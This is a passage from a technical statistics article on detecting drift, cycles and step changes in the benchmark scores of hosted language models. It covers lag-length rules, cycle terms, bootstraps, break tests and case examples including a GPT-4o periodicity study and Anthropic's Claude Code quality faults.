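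Load can slow a service without affecting its answers. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran the same task on GPT-4.1 over five days that included a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but average performance stayed fairly stable. Five days are too few to rule out a small cycle.

No direct reply to the GPT-4o study or replication of it seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest independent check is *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between March and May 2026 and recorded the times of 50,173 calls. For each system, they measured how much knowing the time of the call improved predictions of whether an answer was correct, after accounting for differences between questions, benchmarks and ways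 of reaching the model.

Separate terms for the 24 hours of the day raised the share of variance explained by at most 0.11 percentage points, and terms for the seven days of the week raised it by at most 0.04. Extra terms improve the fit slightly even when they have no real effect, so these results give no sign of a cycle. They do not refute the GPT-4o result, because the models and questions were different. Wang and colleagues also collected the data for most combinations of benchmark and system within a few days, so a weekly pattern would have been hard to see.

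The published spectrum is therefore weak evidence for a cycle. A small daily or weekly cycle may well exist, but the 20% figure is probably much too high.

### How to settle the question

Anyone could use the study's public data and code to correct the threshold for the number of frequencies tested. The analyst would record the highest power at any frequency in each shuffled series, then require a peak in the original series to exceed 95% of those maxima. This threshold would still not account for slow, irregular movements, which shuffling removes and which can raise the power at long periods without being cycles. Even if a weekly peak passed this stricter test, the highs and lows in the scores would still need to fall at the same times each week.

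Fitting a single seven-day wave to all 702 time points would be more sensitive than averaging 22-day segments, because a true weekly cycle keeps the same period and timing throughout the study. Independent noise would give that wave an amplitude above 0.011 only 5% of the time, so the weekly cycle should show up clearly if its published amplitude of 0.0159 is accurate. Testing two or three periods chosen in advance also avoids most of the false positives that come from testing 87.

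Splitting the data would provide another check. The analyst calculates the 56 slot averages separately for the first and the last six full weeks and correlates the two sets. If cycles made up 20% of the variance, the correlation would be about 0.6. If they made up 3%, it would be about 0.16, and without cycles it would be near zero. With 56 slots the correlation has a standard error of about 0.13, so this test could easily confirm or reject the 20% figure but could not reliably detect a cycle of 3%. (These are reconstructions that assume the rest of the variance is independent noise.)

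New data would be more convincing, because the hypothesis and the analysis would be fixed before anyone saw the scores. Twelve more weeks of queries to GPT-4o or another hosted model would show whether the same slots score high and low again. A control series from a locally hosted model, collected over the same weeks, would help identify the cause.

### Removing cycles from the slope

An evaluator does not have to know whether a cycle exists before protecting the slope against it. One way is to give each slot of the week its own level:

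y_t = γ_s(t) + βt + u_t,

where s(t) is the slot in which time point t falls. With runs every three hours there are 56 slots, and the regression includes an indicator for each, a variable equal to 1 in that slot and 0 elsewhere. The slope then depends only on comparisons within slots, such as this Tuesday at noon against earlier Tuesdays at noon. Any pattern that repeats every week drops out, whatever its shape.

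Slot indicators discard the information in comparisons between different parts of the same week. This raises the standard error of the slope by only 0.3% in a twelve-week study, but by 15% in a two-week study. Estimating 56 levels also makes the residuals too small. Unless the software corrects for the number of terms, the usual standard error would be about 4% too low in a series of 702 readings and about 14% too low in a four-week series.

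Another option is to add a few sine and cosine terms. For a cycle with period P, these are

a sin(2πt/P) + b cos(2πt/P).

The regression estimates a and b along with the slope, and a and b together can fit a wave of any amplitude and timing. Four terms cover a weekly and a daily wave. Four more, with periods of 21 and 28 hours, cover the modulation that Tschisgale and Wulff propose. This method works with irregular schedules and needs far fewer terms than slot indicators, but it can miss patterns with sharp edges. For example, a single weekly wave captures 61% of the variance of a weekend dip, and adding a wave of half the period raises this to 84%.

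A third method is to average each full week and fit the line to those averages. A pattern that repeats every week shifts every average by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the slope. With n weeks, the evaluator compares the t-statistic with a Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For twelve weeks, the 5% threshold is 2.23, so the smallest drift that would count as significant is about 14% larger than with a threshold of 1.96. This is a modest loss of sensitivity for a test that doesn't require choosing a lag length.

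Weekly averages need complete weeks, so the GPT-4o series would lose its last 30 time points. Any gap within a week can bias that week's average if scores depend on the slot. Using the t distribution requires independent weekly averages, which is a reasonable assumption when deviations fade within a day or two. If a slow component makes up 3% of the variance and its deviations take 4.3 days to halve, neighbouring weekly averages have a correlation of about 0.28 (a reconstructed figure), and the test will give too many false alarms.

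The costs of all three methods fall quickly as a study gets longer. The figures below assume independent noise and complete weeks.

| Length | False drift from a 3-point weekly wave, at worst | Extra standard error, slot indicators | Extra standard error, one weekly wave | 5% threshold, weekly averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2.9 points | 15% | 9% | No test possible |
| 4 weeks | 1.4 points | 3% | 2% | 4.30 |
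| 8 weeks | 0.7 points | 0.8% | 0.5% | 2.45 |
| 12 weeks | 0.5 points | 0.3% | 0.2% | 2.23 |

Slot indicators are the best default for a study of eight weeks or more with a regular schedule, and weekly averages are a useful check on the result. Sine and cosine terms suit shorter studies. In a two-week study, no method can reliably separate a weekly cycle from a trend.

Whichever terms the evaluator uses should go into the same regression as the date. Subtracting the slot averages before fitting a line removes part of any real drift, because later slots in the week also come at later dates. This removes a quarter of the drift in a two-week study, but less than 1% in a twelve-week one.

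Drift can also create a false cycle. *Annual modulations from secular variations* (2020) describes this error in physics, where researchers look for a signal with a yearly cycle on top of a slowly changing background. Subtracting each year's average from a steady decline leaves a sawtooth, which falls through the year and jumps back up at the start of the next one. A sine wave fits this sawtooth quite well. An evaluator who subtracted each week's average from drifting scores would likewise find a false weekly cycle and would remove nearly all of the drift.

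In the GPT-4o study, these corrections would hardly have changed the slope. The series lasted about twelve and a half weeks, close to the length at which a simple weekly wave distorts the slope least. Even if the published weekly amplitude of 0.0159 is entirely real, it could have added no more than 0.0003 to the total drift. Over exactly twelve weeks, the limit would have been 0.0025.

Both figures are small compared with the fitted trend. Another version of Tschisgale and Wulff's article, *Evidence for Daily and Weekly Periodic Variability in GPT-4o Performance*, gives the slope as 0.000165 points a day, or about 0.014 over the whole study. Tschisgale and Wulff print this slope as positive but its t-statistic as negative, so one of the signs must be wrong. Taken at face value, the magnitudes of the slope and t-statistic imply a standard error of about 0.014 for the total drift, somewhat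 larger than the 0.011 expected from independent noise.

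## Choosing the lag length when cycles are possible

The standard error behind that figure of 0.014 also depends on the lag length S, the cut-off in the Newey-West weights. Tschisgale and Wulff set S to cover seven days, while the usual textbook rules would have covered less than one. The choice needs care with evaluation scores, because a lag length that works reasonably well for slow random movement can work badly for a regular cycle.

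### What the common rules give

The table applies several rules to a series of T = 702 three-hourly time points.

| Rule | S | Time covered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 × T^(1/3) | 7 | 21 hours | Most accurate variance estimate under mild autocorrelation |
| 4(T/100)^(2/9) | 6 or 7 | 18 to 21 hours | Preliminary step of an automatic method |
| 1.3 × √T | 35 | 4.4 days | Balance of false alarms and power under strong autocorrelation |
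| 1.9 × √T | 51 | 6.4 days | Similar balance, with missed effects in place of power loss |
| Longest expected cycle | 56 | 7 days | Dependence lasts no longer than a week |

The first rule assumes that the products of the explanatory variable and the error follow an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.25. Stock (2015) notes in *Heteroskedasticity- and Autocorrelation-Robust Inference* that this happens when the explanatory variable and the error each have a coefficient of 0.5. In a drift test the explanatory variable is the date, which changes very little from one step to the next, so the products have almost the same autocorrelation as the errors. The rule therefore suits errors with a coefficient of about 0.25.

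Agreement between the first two rules is little evidence that the resulting test is reliable, because both rules come from work that aimed to estimate the long-run variance accurately. In their slides, Lazarus and colleagues imagine a researcher who notices that the two rules give the same answer and concludes that it must be right.

All the rules except the last set the lag length in steps, regardless of how long a step is. Over the same three months, the cube-root rule would cover 4 days of daily scores, 21 hours of three-hourly scores and 10 hours of hourly scores. The rule 1.3√T would cover 13 days, 4.4 days and 2.5 days respectively. But a fault in a provider's servers that affects scores for two days does so however often the evaluator runs the test. An evaluator who samples more often and keeps using a textbook rule will therefore allow for less of the dependence.

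### Choosing the lag from the data

The cube-root rule comes from Andrews (1991), in *Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimation*, which looks for the lag length with the smallest mean squared error, the squared bias plus the variance of the estimate. For Newey-West weights, the relative bias is about −q/S and the relative variance is about 4S/(3T). Here q measures how slowly the autocovariances fade:

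q = 2(γ₁ + 2γ₂ + 3γ₃ + …)/Ω,

where γ_j is the autocovariance at lag j and Ω is the long-run variance. The mean squared error is then q²/S² + 4S/(3T), which is smallest when

S = (1.5q²T)^(1/3).

For an AR(1) with coefficient ρ, q equals 2ρ/(1 − ρ²). Setting ρ to 0.25 gives S = 0.75T^(1/3), the textbook rule.

Andrews also proposed estimating q from the data. EViews' *Long-run Covariance Estimation*, a software manual, describes the usual version, which fits an AR(1) to each series of products and calculates q from the fitted coefficients. This works when an AR(1) describes the data, but sampling noise can make it fail. Take the earlier example of a slow component that makes up 3% of the variance and carries over 90% of its value at each step. The lag-one autocorrelation is only 0.027, and the formula for an AR(1) with that coefficient gives S = 1.5, which is almost no allowance for autocorrelation.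 Using the true autocovariances instead gives q = 3.5 and S = 23. (Both lag lengths are reconstructions.)

Newey and West (1994) avoid the AR(1) assumption in *Automatic Lag Selection in Covariance Matrix Estimation*. Their method adds up the first few estimated autocovariances to get q, then puts q into the same formula for S. They use 4(T/100)^(2/9) to set how many autocovariances to include in the sum, and textbooks later adopted this expression as the lag length itself.

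With 702 time points and six preliminary lags, Newey and West's method would choose an S of about 8 in the same example if it had the exact autocovariances. The estimated ones are so noisy that the chosen S would depend mostly on chance, typically falling between about 2 and 11 (a reconstruction). In Newey and West's simulations, the method performed tolerably well but still distorted the false-alarm rate.

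Automatic rules can fail even when persistence is easy to see. The slides by Lazarus and colleagues include tests of a mean on AR(1) series with a coefficient of 0.9. One automatic rule, used with smoother weights than Newey-West's and with fixed-b critical values, still gave false alarms in 28% of series at a nominal 5% level.

*Automatic Order, Bandwidth Selection and Flaws of Eigen Adjustment in HAC Estimation* (Li and Hurvich, 2025) tries to improve the automatic methods by using cross-validation to choose the lag length together with the number of autoregressive terms in prewhitening, which removes some autocorrelation before the main calculation. The theory assumes stationary explanatory variables, so it does not cover a trend. Li and Hurvich also found that a common safeguard for prewhitening can distort the fitted coefficients by more than half when an explanatory variable has a mean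 far from zero. A date counted from 1 has such a mean, so anyone using that safeguard should centre the dates first.

### Why a test needs a longer lag

Choosing the lag length that minimises the mean squared error of the variance estimate tolerates too much bias and produces lags that are too short for accurate testing. Stock explains that the excess of false alarms depends on the bias itself, while mean squared error counts only its square. If the estimate is 10% too low, the squared bias is 0.01, which looks negligible next to the variance, but the false-alarm rate depends on the full 10%.

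Lazarus and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of two squared quantities, the excess of false alarms over 5% (weight 0.9) and the largest loss of power (weight 0.1). The excess is roughly proportional to q/S and the power loss to S/T, so the best S is proportional to √(qT). They assume an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.7, which gives S = 1.3√T. The multiplier would be 0.35 with a coefficient of 0.1 and 2.42 with a coefficient of 0.9.

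For the slow component in the example, the same calculation gives S = 39, close to the 35 from the standard rule (a reconstruction). The errors don't resemble an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.7, but their autocovariances take about as long to fade relative to their sum. So 1.3√T is a reasonable choice for a noisy score series without cycles.

The exact multiplier is partly a matter of preference. In reply to comments on the paper, Lazarus and colleagues showed that weighing false alarms against missed effects, with similar priorities, gives 1.9√T. They also conceded that their lags were longer than necessary in some of their simulations, but argued that a fixed rule has to control false alarms under moderate as well as low dependence.

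### How the estimator responds to a cycle

None of these rules considers cycles. To see what a cycle does, recall that the Newey-West estimate equals a sum of squared totals, one for each window of S neighbouring positions, divided by S. Suppose the errors include a wave with amplitude A and frequency w, measured in radians per time point. A wave that repeats every P time points has w = 2π/P. Adding up S neighbouring values produces another wave of the same frequency, with amplitude

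A × sin(Sw/2)/sin(w/2),

apart from its sign. The average square of a wave is half its squared amplitude. Squaring the window totals, averaging them and dividing by S therefore shows that the wave adds (A²/2) × F(w) to the estimated long-run variance, where

F(w) = (1/S) × (sin(Sw/2)/sin(w/2))².

The wave's variance is A²/2, so F(w) is the weight the estimator gives it. Independent noise gets a weight of 1. A very slow wave gets a weight close to S, because it hardly changes within a window and its values add up instead of cancelling.

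This is a special case of a result that Stock derives: a weighted sum of autocovariances is also a weighted average of the strength of the series at different frequencies. According to lecture notes from the NBER (2008), the American economics research organisation, the weights should concentrate near frequency zero as a series gets longer, since the long-run variance describes movement at that frequency. A large weight is appropriate for slow random movement, because such movement makes the slope uncertain.

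A fixed cycle, by contrast, would have the same highs and lows at the same times if someone could repeat the study over the same dates. It can bias the slope slightly, as the previous section showed, but it does not make the slope vary between repetitions, so any weight it receives introduces error into the standard error.

F(w) is zero when S is a whole number of periods, because the highs and lows cancel inside every complete window. With three-hourly scores, a window of 56 time points covers one week. It holds one period of a weekly wave, seven of a daily wave, and, for the two waves that Tschisgale and Wulff expected, six periods of 28 hours and eight of 21 hours. All of these cancel, as does any other pattern that repeats exactly every week.

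The seven-day lag in the GPT-4o study therefore keeps such cycles almost entirely out of the standard error. Even if S was 57, a weekly wave has a weight of only 1/57. To set S to exactly 56, users enter 55 in statsmodels or Stata, and 56 in EViews, where the input is the bandwidth S itself.

### A weekly wave and a slow component

Suppose the scores contain an unmodelled weekly wave with an amplitude of 3 points on a 100-point scale (A = 0.03). Its variance is 0.03²/2 = 0.00045, which is small compared with the sampling variance of 0.00676. But with S = 7, the wave's variance has a weight of 6.65 and adds 0.0030 to the estimated variance. This makes the estimated variance 44% too large and the standard error 20% too large.

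The next table compares this error with the error from slow random movement. Each entry in the last three columns is the typical Newey-West standard error divided by the correct one. The slow components each make up 3% of the variance and differ in how long a deviation takes to halve. All entries are reconstructed from the formulas for long series and don't account for noise in the estimate.

| S | Time covered | Weekly wave of 3 points | Slow component, 20 hours | Slow component, 4.3 days |
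|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 hours | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 21 | 2.6 days | 1.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 35 | 4.4 days | 1.23 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 56 | 7 days | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 112 | 14 days | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

An unmodelled weekly wave makes the test too cautious. With S = 7 or S = 35, a nominal 5% test would give false alarms less than 2% of the time, but it would also lose power. It would detect a drift only about half the time when it should detect it 66% of the time. The effect does not decline steadily as S grows. It is worst at S = 21, and a lag length of a week and a half would again make the standard error 12% too large.

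A daily wave matters much less. At S = 7 and S = 35 its weight is below 0.2, so a 3-point daily wave would raise the standard error by less than 1%.

The cancellation at S = 56 is slightly incomplete because windows that extend past either end of the series contain only part of a week. In a series of 702 time points, these partial windows add an average of about 4%, across the possible timings of the wave, to the standard error that general regression software computes.

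Slow random movement has the opposite effect and makes the test find drift too often. If deviations halve in 20 hours, S = 7 gives a standard error 14% too small and a false-alarm rate of about 9%. With S = 56, the standard error is only 3% too small and the false-alarm rate is just under 6%. If deviations take 4.3 days to halve, the standard error is still much too small even with a two-week lag.

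The two errors can also cancel each other. If a series contained both the weekly wave and the faster slow component, S = 7 would give a standard error within about 1% of the correct value. This would be a coincidence, and the errors would no longer cancel if the wave were slightly larger or the component more persistent. Removing the cycle in the regression is safer, because S then only needs to account for random movement.

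The equal-weighted cosine test, which measures slow movement with a set of slow waves instead of autocovariances, has a similar problem. Lazarus and colleagues recommend 0.4T^(2/3) waves, or 31 for this series. The 25th wave matches a weekly cycle almost exactly, so a 3-point weekly cycle would raise the standard error by more than half (a reconstruction). In their reply to comments, they accept the econometrician Ulrich Müller's suggestion to use no more than 20 waves, to limit false alarms in very long series. Here the cap would also exclude almost all of the weekly cycle, since the 20th wave has a period of 8.8 days. A trend test also needs different curves from the standard cosines, as an earlier section explained.

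### What a long lag costs

A longer lag makes the standard error noisier, which raises the significance threshold and reduces the test's power. The table shows approximately how large these effects are for 702 time points with independent noise. Its figures apply to the standard error computed from residuals and use the same rough calculation for trends as before. The last column is for a drift that an ideal test, using the true long-run variance, would detect 66% of the time. Lazarus and colleagues found that the loss of power is greatest for drifts of about that size.

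| S | Typical error in the standard error | 5% threshold | Chance of detecting the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6% | 2.00 | 65% |
| 35 | 13% | 2.15 | 63% |
| 56 | 16% | 2.28 | 61% |
| 112 | 23% | 2.72 | 56% |

Increasing S from 7 to 56 lowers power by about 4 percentage points, much less than the roughly 15 percentage points lost at S = 7 when the scores contain an unmodelled 3-point weekly wave. Increasing S to two weeks lowers power by another 5 points and helps only if the scores contain movements that last for many days.

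Some tests set S equal to the length of the series. In simulations by Lazarus and colleagues with 200 readings and an AR(1) coefficient of 0.7, this reduced power by up to 23 percentage points, compared with 3 for the textbook lag. But it gave far fewer false alarms. In their slides, with a coefficient of 0.9 and fixed-b thresholds, the false alarm rate was 9% for the full-length lag and 36% for a lag chosen to minimise mean squared error. An evaluator who expects strong persistence might accept the loss of power, but it would be wasteful for a series that is mostly sampling noise.

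The noise in a long-lag standard error also makes the GPT-4o result harder to interpret. The implied standard error of 0.014 is roughly 30% above the value for independent noise. A weekly cycle can't explain much of this excess, because a seven-day lag cancels nearly all of the cycle's effect, but slow random movement might. Chance could also account for most of it, because the standard error that regression software computes is noisier than the residual version in the table and would typically be off by about 20% at this lag length.

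### A procedure for studies of eight weeks or more

The following steps allow for both cycles and slow movement. An evaluator should settle them before the first query.

1. Include terms for daily and weekly cycles in the same regression as the date. For a regular schedule, indicators for each slot of the week are the simplest choice.
2. Set S to one week: 7 for daily scores, 56 for three-hourly scores and 168 for hourly scores. Consider two weeks only if the study lasts about six months or if slow movement seems likely.
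3. Find the threshold by simulation. Generate several thousand series of independent random noise with the same dates and gaps, run the same regression with the same S on each, and take the value that the absolute t-statistic exceeds 5% of the time.
4. Repeat the test with half and twice the main S, using a separate threshold for each, and report all three results.

The cycle terms are the main way to remove a fixed cycle, and the one-week lag is a backup in case they miss part of it. If the strength of the cycle varies irregularly from week to week, neither will remove it completely, and some of what remains is real uncertainty that the standard error should include.

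The simulated threshold accounts for the cycle terms, any gaps and the software's version of the standard error, so the evaluator doesn't need a published table that matches the study. The threshold does not correct the bias from persistence that lasts longer than S.

For the GPT-4o series, the fourth step would mean testing at S = 28, 56 and 112. The evaluator should name one of these as the main result in advance, because picking the most favourable of three p-values afterwards would push the false-alarm rate above 5%. The other two show how much the conclusion depends on the lag. With independent noise, the standard error should be about the same at all three lags. With the slow component that takes 4.3 days to halve, it would be about 29% larger at S = 112 than at S = 28. A standard error that keeps growing with S therefore suggests slow movement, though noise can produce the same pattern.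 If the slope is significant at 28 but not at 56 or 112, the report should describe the evidence for drift as weak.

### Checking the result with a block bootstrap

A block bootstrap builds artificial series from pieces of the real one. The evaluator first fits the regression with the trend and cycle terms and cuts the residuals into one-week blocks. The evaluator then draws blocks at random, with replacement, until they match the original series in length, and adds back the fitted level and cycles but not the trend. The resulting series has no drift but keeps the dependence within each week. The evaluator runs the full trend test on a thousand or more such series. The p-value is the share of them whose t-statistic is at least as far from zero as that of the real series.

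All blocks should start at the same slot of the week, so that any remaining cycle stays aligned. The GPT-4o series has 12 complete blocks, and its 30 leftover time points would have to go in a shorter block at the end.

The bootstrap should be used to compare t-statistics, not just to calculate a standard error. With week-long blocks, a bootstrap standard error would mostly repeat the result for S = 56, because the variance of a randomly drawn block's total is close to the average squared window total already calculated in Newey-West. The distribution of the t-statistics adds information because it reflects the actual shape of the scores and the noise in the standard error. Like the one-week lag, however, the bootstrap understates movements that last longer than a week, because dependence breaks wherever two blocks meet in the artificial series.

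Random drawing also moves noisy weeks to new positions. If the variance changed during the study, for example because the number of repeats fell, it is better to leave every week in place and multiply all of that week's residuals by either 1 or −1, chosen at random. Twelve weeks allow 4,096 combinations of signs, which is enough for a 5% test.

Lazarus and colleagues left bootstrap methods out of their comparison because they wanted procedures that are quick and easy to run in standard software. Speed hardly matters for one regression on 700 averages, but the bootstrap is still better as a check than as the main test because 12 blocks are a small sample of the problems that can occur in a week.

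### Studies of three or four weeks

A one-week lag is too long for a short study. With four weeks of three-hourly scores, S = 56 is a quarter of the series. The rough calculation then gives a threshold of about 3.5, but it becomes unreliable at such long lags. A bootstrap with week-long blocks doesn't help either, because four weeks allow only 16 combinations of signs.

The regression then has to remove the weekly cycle by itself, with one sine and cosine pair for the week and another for the day. The lag can be a whole number of days, which cancels any daily pattern the regression misses. For three or four weeks of three-hourly scores, 1.3√T gives 17 to 20, so two days (S = 16) or three days (S = 24) would be suitable. With S = 24, the threshold is about 2.6 for three weeks and 2.4 for four.

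With ten queries per time point and the sampling noise of the GPT-4o study, a drift would be significant only if it totaled at least about 6 points over three weeks, or a little under 5 over four. These figures are a reconstruction. An evaluator who suspects a smaller drift should continue the same schedule to at least eight weeks and fix the new end date before looking at the slope.

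## When the change is not a straight line

The thresholds so far apply to the slope of a straight line, but there is little reason to expect a model's score to follow one. Providers replace software on a particular day, which can shift the score in a single step, and faults begin and end, which can shift it temporarily. Least squares fits a slope to either kind of change, and the size of that slope depends heavily on when the change happened.

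### Steps and dips

Suppose the expected score shifts by d at a fraction c of the way through the window and stays at its new level. Putting this step into the least-squares formula gives

total drift = 6dc(1 − c).

If scores change by d in a single step halfway through the window, the fitted total drift is 1.5d, 50% more than the real change. If the step comes nine tenths of the way through, the fitted drift is only 0.54d. The fitted drift exceeds the real change whenever the step falls between 21% and 79% of the way through. A fitted drift of −3 points could therefore come from a drop of 2 points halfway through the window or a drop of 5.6 points nine tenths of the way through.

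A dip is a step down followed by a step back up. If it has depth d, lasts for a fraction f of the window and is centred at fraction m, then

total drift = 12df(½ − m).

A dip in the exact middle of the series doesn't change the fitted slope, however deep it is. In a study as long as the GPT-4o one, a one-week dip of 10 points at the end would produce a fitted decline of 4.4 points, about four times the standard error under independent noise. The same dip at the start would produce a rise of 4.4 points. Nobody can tell a dip in the final week from a lasting drop without later scores.

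Fitting a line to a step also raises the standard error, because the residuals still contain slow movement that the Newey-West formula includes in its estimate of uncertainty. With S = 56, a 3-point step in the middle of the GPT-4o series would raise the residual-based standard error by roughly 15% (a reconstruction).

### Three faults in Claude Code

Sudden changes can look like a slow decline. For example, Anthropic traced complaints about problems in its coding product in the spring of 2026 to three changes in the software around the models.

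| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests, no figure given |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | None published |
| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% drop on one evaluation |

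Each change started on a definite date, but it did not affect all users from that date. Users who had set the reasoning effort by hand could avoid the new default. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and from then on the model lost its earlier reasoning at every turn. Some users were therefore affected by one fault, some by two and some by none. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, which was at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

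Suppose, for illustration, that each change lowered the average score across all users by 2 points while it was in force. A linear trend fitted to daily scores from February 15 to April 6 would fall by 4.8 points, although the average fell by 4, in two steps. Extending the window to April 30 would reduce the fitted fall to 0.5 points, because the early part of the low-scoring period would then lie near the middle of the window and the scores would recover before the end.

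The drop caused by the instruction to keep replies short would have been almost impossible to detect by fitting a straight line. A 3-point dip lasting four days changes the total rise or fall of a line fitted over twelve weeks by at most 0.8 points, even if the dip comes at the end. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without seeing a loss. It found the 3% drop later, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

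Better measurements of the product would have helped more than a better trend test. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, though the symptoms match. An evaluator could record such behaviour alongside the scores, and keep separate series for default settings, fixed settings and resumed sessions, because pooling them would make several distinct steps look like a single gradual trend.

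### GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

It is easy to see a step that isn't there when there are few readings. During a nine-day trial of GardenBench, the daily benchmark described earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on July 26. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report a "slight decrease" the next day. On July 29, OpenAI announced on X that it had altered the model after release. The researchers suggest that such changes may have worsened its performance within days.

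The scores give little support to this. The score on the day after the highest one is always lower, so there would have been a fall from the peak even if the model had not changed. Sampling noise could also account for a slight fall. If each of about 100 questions had a 73% chance of a correct answer, the difference between two days would have a standard error of about 6 points. The true standard error is probably smaller, because the model almost always gets some questions right and almost always gets others wrong. The model also averaged 73% in the second half of August, which does not suggest a lasting loss.

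The announcement says little about quality. It probably referred to an OpenAI engineering post from the same day, *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), which describes rewritten kernels, new ways of distributing requests and an improved draft model, a small model that proposes several tokens for the main model to check at once. Such changes can alter a model's answers. OpenAI reports lower costs and no loss of quality, but doesn't give the dates the changes took effect. Without those dates, nobody can check whether any of them fell between the runs of July 26 and July 27.

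### Testing for a step on a known or unknown date

If a provider announces an update in advance, an evaluator can test directly for a step in the scores on that date. The regression replaces the date with an indicator equal to 0 before the update and 1 after it, and the indicator's coefficient estimates the size of the step. Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that a significant result may still reflect a change on some other date. The ordinary significance threshold applies only if the evaluator chose the date without looking at the scores.

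When the date of the change is unknown, the evaluator can try every date within a range and keep the largest test statistic. Donald Andrews worked out the theory for this search in 1993, and the corrected thresholds are in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*. If the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the series, the squared t-statistic for a change in level must exceed 8.68 at the 5% level, compared with a simulated threshold of 3.79 for a single date fixed at the middle. The search therefore raises the threshold for the t-statistic itself from about 1.95 to 2.95.

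The threshold is higher because every extra date gives noise another chance to produce a large difference. Neighbouring dates split the series in almost the same way, so searching 500 dates is far from equivalent to running 500 independent tests. Even so, an evaluator who searched with a threshold of 1.96 would find a break in about a third of series that had none (a reconstruction). Searching closer to the ends raises the threshold further, to 3.12 for the t-statistic when only the first and last 5% are left out.

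The next table compares the trend test with a break test for a 3-point step in a series like the GPT-4o one. The table is a reconstruction that assumes independent noise of known size. Its last column gives the typical t-statistic at the step's true date.

| Position of the step | Fitted total drift | Trend test, threshold 1.96 | Break test, threshold 2.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the window | 4.5 points | 4.1 | 4.8 |
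| 75% | 3.4 points | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 85% | 2.3 points | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 1.6 points | 1.5 | 2.9, outside the usual search |

A trend test detects steps near the middle of a series well, because its threshold is lower than the break test's, which makes up for the poor fit of a straight line to a step. If such a step were only 2 points, the trend test would detect it about 79% of the time, while the break test's statistic at the true date would pass its threshold about 60% of the time. The break test is more useful when the change comes early or late in the series.

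The date of a break is uncertain even when the break is statistically significant. By the standard large-sample formula, a 95% confidence interval for a 3-point step in this series would extend about ten days on either side of the estimate (a reconstruction). Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, report that intervals of this type contain the true date less often than they should when breaks are small. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a software release caused the break merely because it falls near the estimated date.

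### Several breaks

A fault that begins and ends produces two breaks. A test designed to find one break can miss the fault, because no single date divides the series into a high part and a low part. Casini and Perron give this case, in which the level returns to where it started, as a reason to test for several breaks at once.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the usual method in 1998. It fits a separate level to each segment and chooses the break dates that minimise the sum of squared residuals.

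1. Test for no breaks against any number up to a maximum, usually five. This "double maximum" test has almost as much power as a test that knows the correct number.
2. If the result is significant, test one break against two by searching for another break inside each segment.
3. Continue with two against three, and so on, until an additional break is not significant.

Because each step in the sequence is another test, Boldea and Hall recommend a 1% significance level for each step when the maximum is five breaks. Casini and Perron warn against relying on the sequence alone because it sometimes stops too early. If the double maximum test finds a break but the test for a single break does not, they advise starting the sequence at a higher number of breaks.

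The method usually requires every segment to contain at least 15% of the series, or about 13 days in the GPT-4o study. In a series of that length, the 15-day reasoning bug in Claude Code would be barely long enough to form a segment, and the four-day prompt change would be too short. Lowering the minimum allows the method to detect shorter faults but raises the thresholds for detecting a break.

The regression should keep its terms for daily and weekly cycles, with the same coefficients in every segment. Letting only the level change gives more power than estimating a new weekly pattern after each break.

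### How autocorrelation imitates a break

When autocorrelated scores stay above or below their average for a while, a search for the best break date tends to pick the edge of that stretch, where the averages on the two sides differ most. Autocorrelation therefore increases false alarms faster in a break search than in a trend test. With the slow component described earlier, which makes up 3% of the variance and halves in 20 hours, ignoring autocorrelation gives false alarms in about 11% of trend tests and about 18% of break searches. These percentages are a reconstruction.

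A HAC standard error is harder to use here than with a straight line. Boldea and Hall point out that one calculated within a short segment is very imprecise. They also advise against taking the residuals from the model with breaks, because that produces too many false alarms in small samples. But Casini and Perron warn that if the residuals come from a model without breaks, a large step remains in them and inflates the estimated long-run variance. The power of some tests then falls towards zero as the step gets larger.

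A bootstrap avoids much of this difficulty because it can use the simple F statistic, which needs no HAC standard error. This statistic compares the sums of squared residuals with and without breaks. The evaluator fits the cycle terms without a break, resamples the residuals in one-week blocks as in the previous section, and repeats the whole search on each artificial series. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the largest statistics from these searches. Boldea and Hall expect a block bootstrap to work with autocorrelated errors, although they say nobody has proved it for several breaks. A real step would still make the artificial series somewhat too variable, so the test loses some power.

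The evaluator should decide before the study whether the slope test or the break search is the main test, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value would produce too many false alarms. The US Geological Survey's *Branch of Systems Analysis Technical Memorandum 91.1* (1991), a guide for its hydrologists, lists the choice between a step and a monotonic trend as the first issue in selecting a method. For a frozen snapshot with no announced changes, the slope test is a sensible main test, since it also responds to most steps.

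### Mann-Kendall and Sen's slope

A monotonic change keeps going in one direction, though not necessarily at a constant rate. The Mann-Kendall test looks for one by comparing every pair of readings. A pair counts +1 if the later score is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if the two are equal. The total, M, is near zero when later scores are as likely to be higher as lower. If the readings are independent and contain no ties, M has variance

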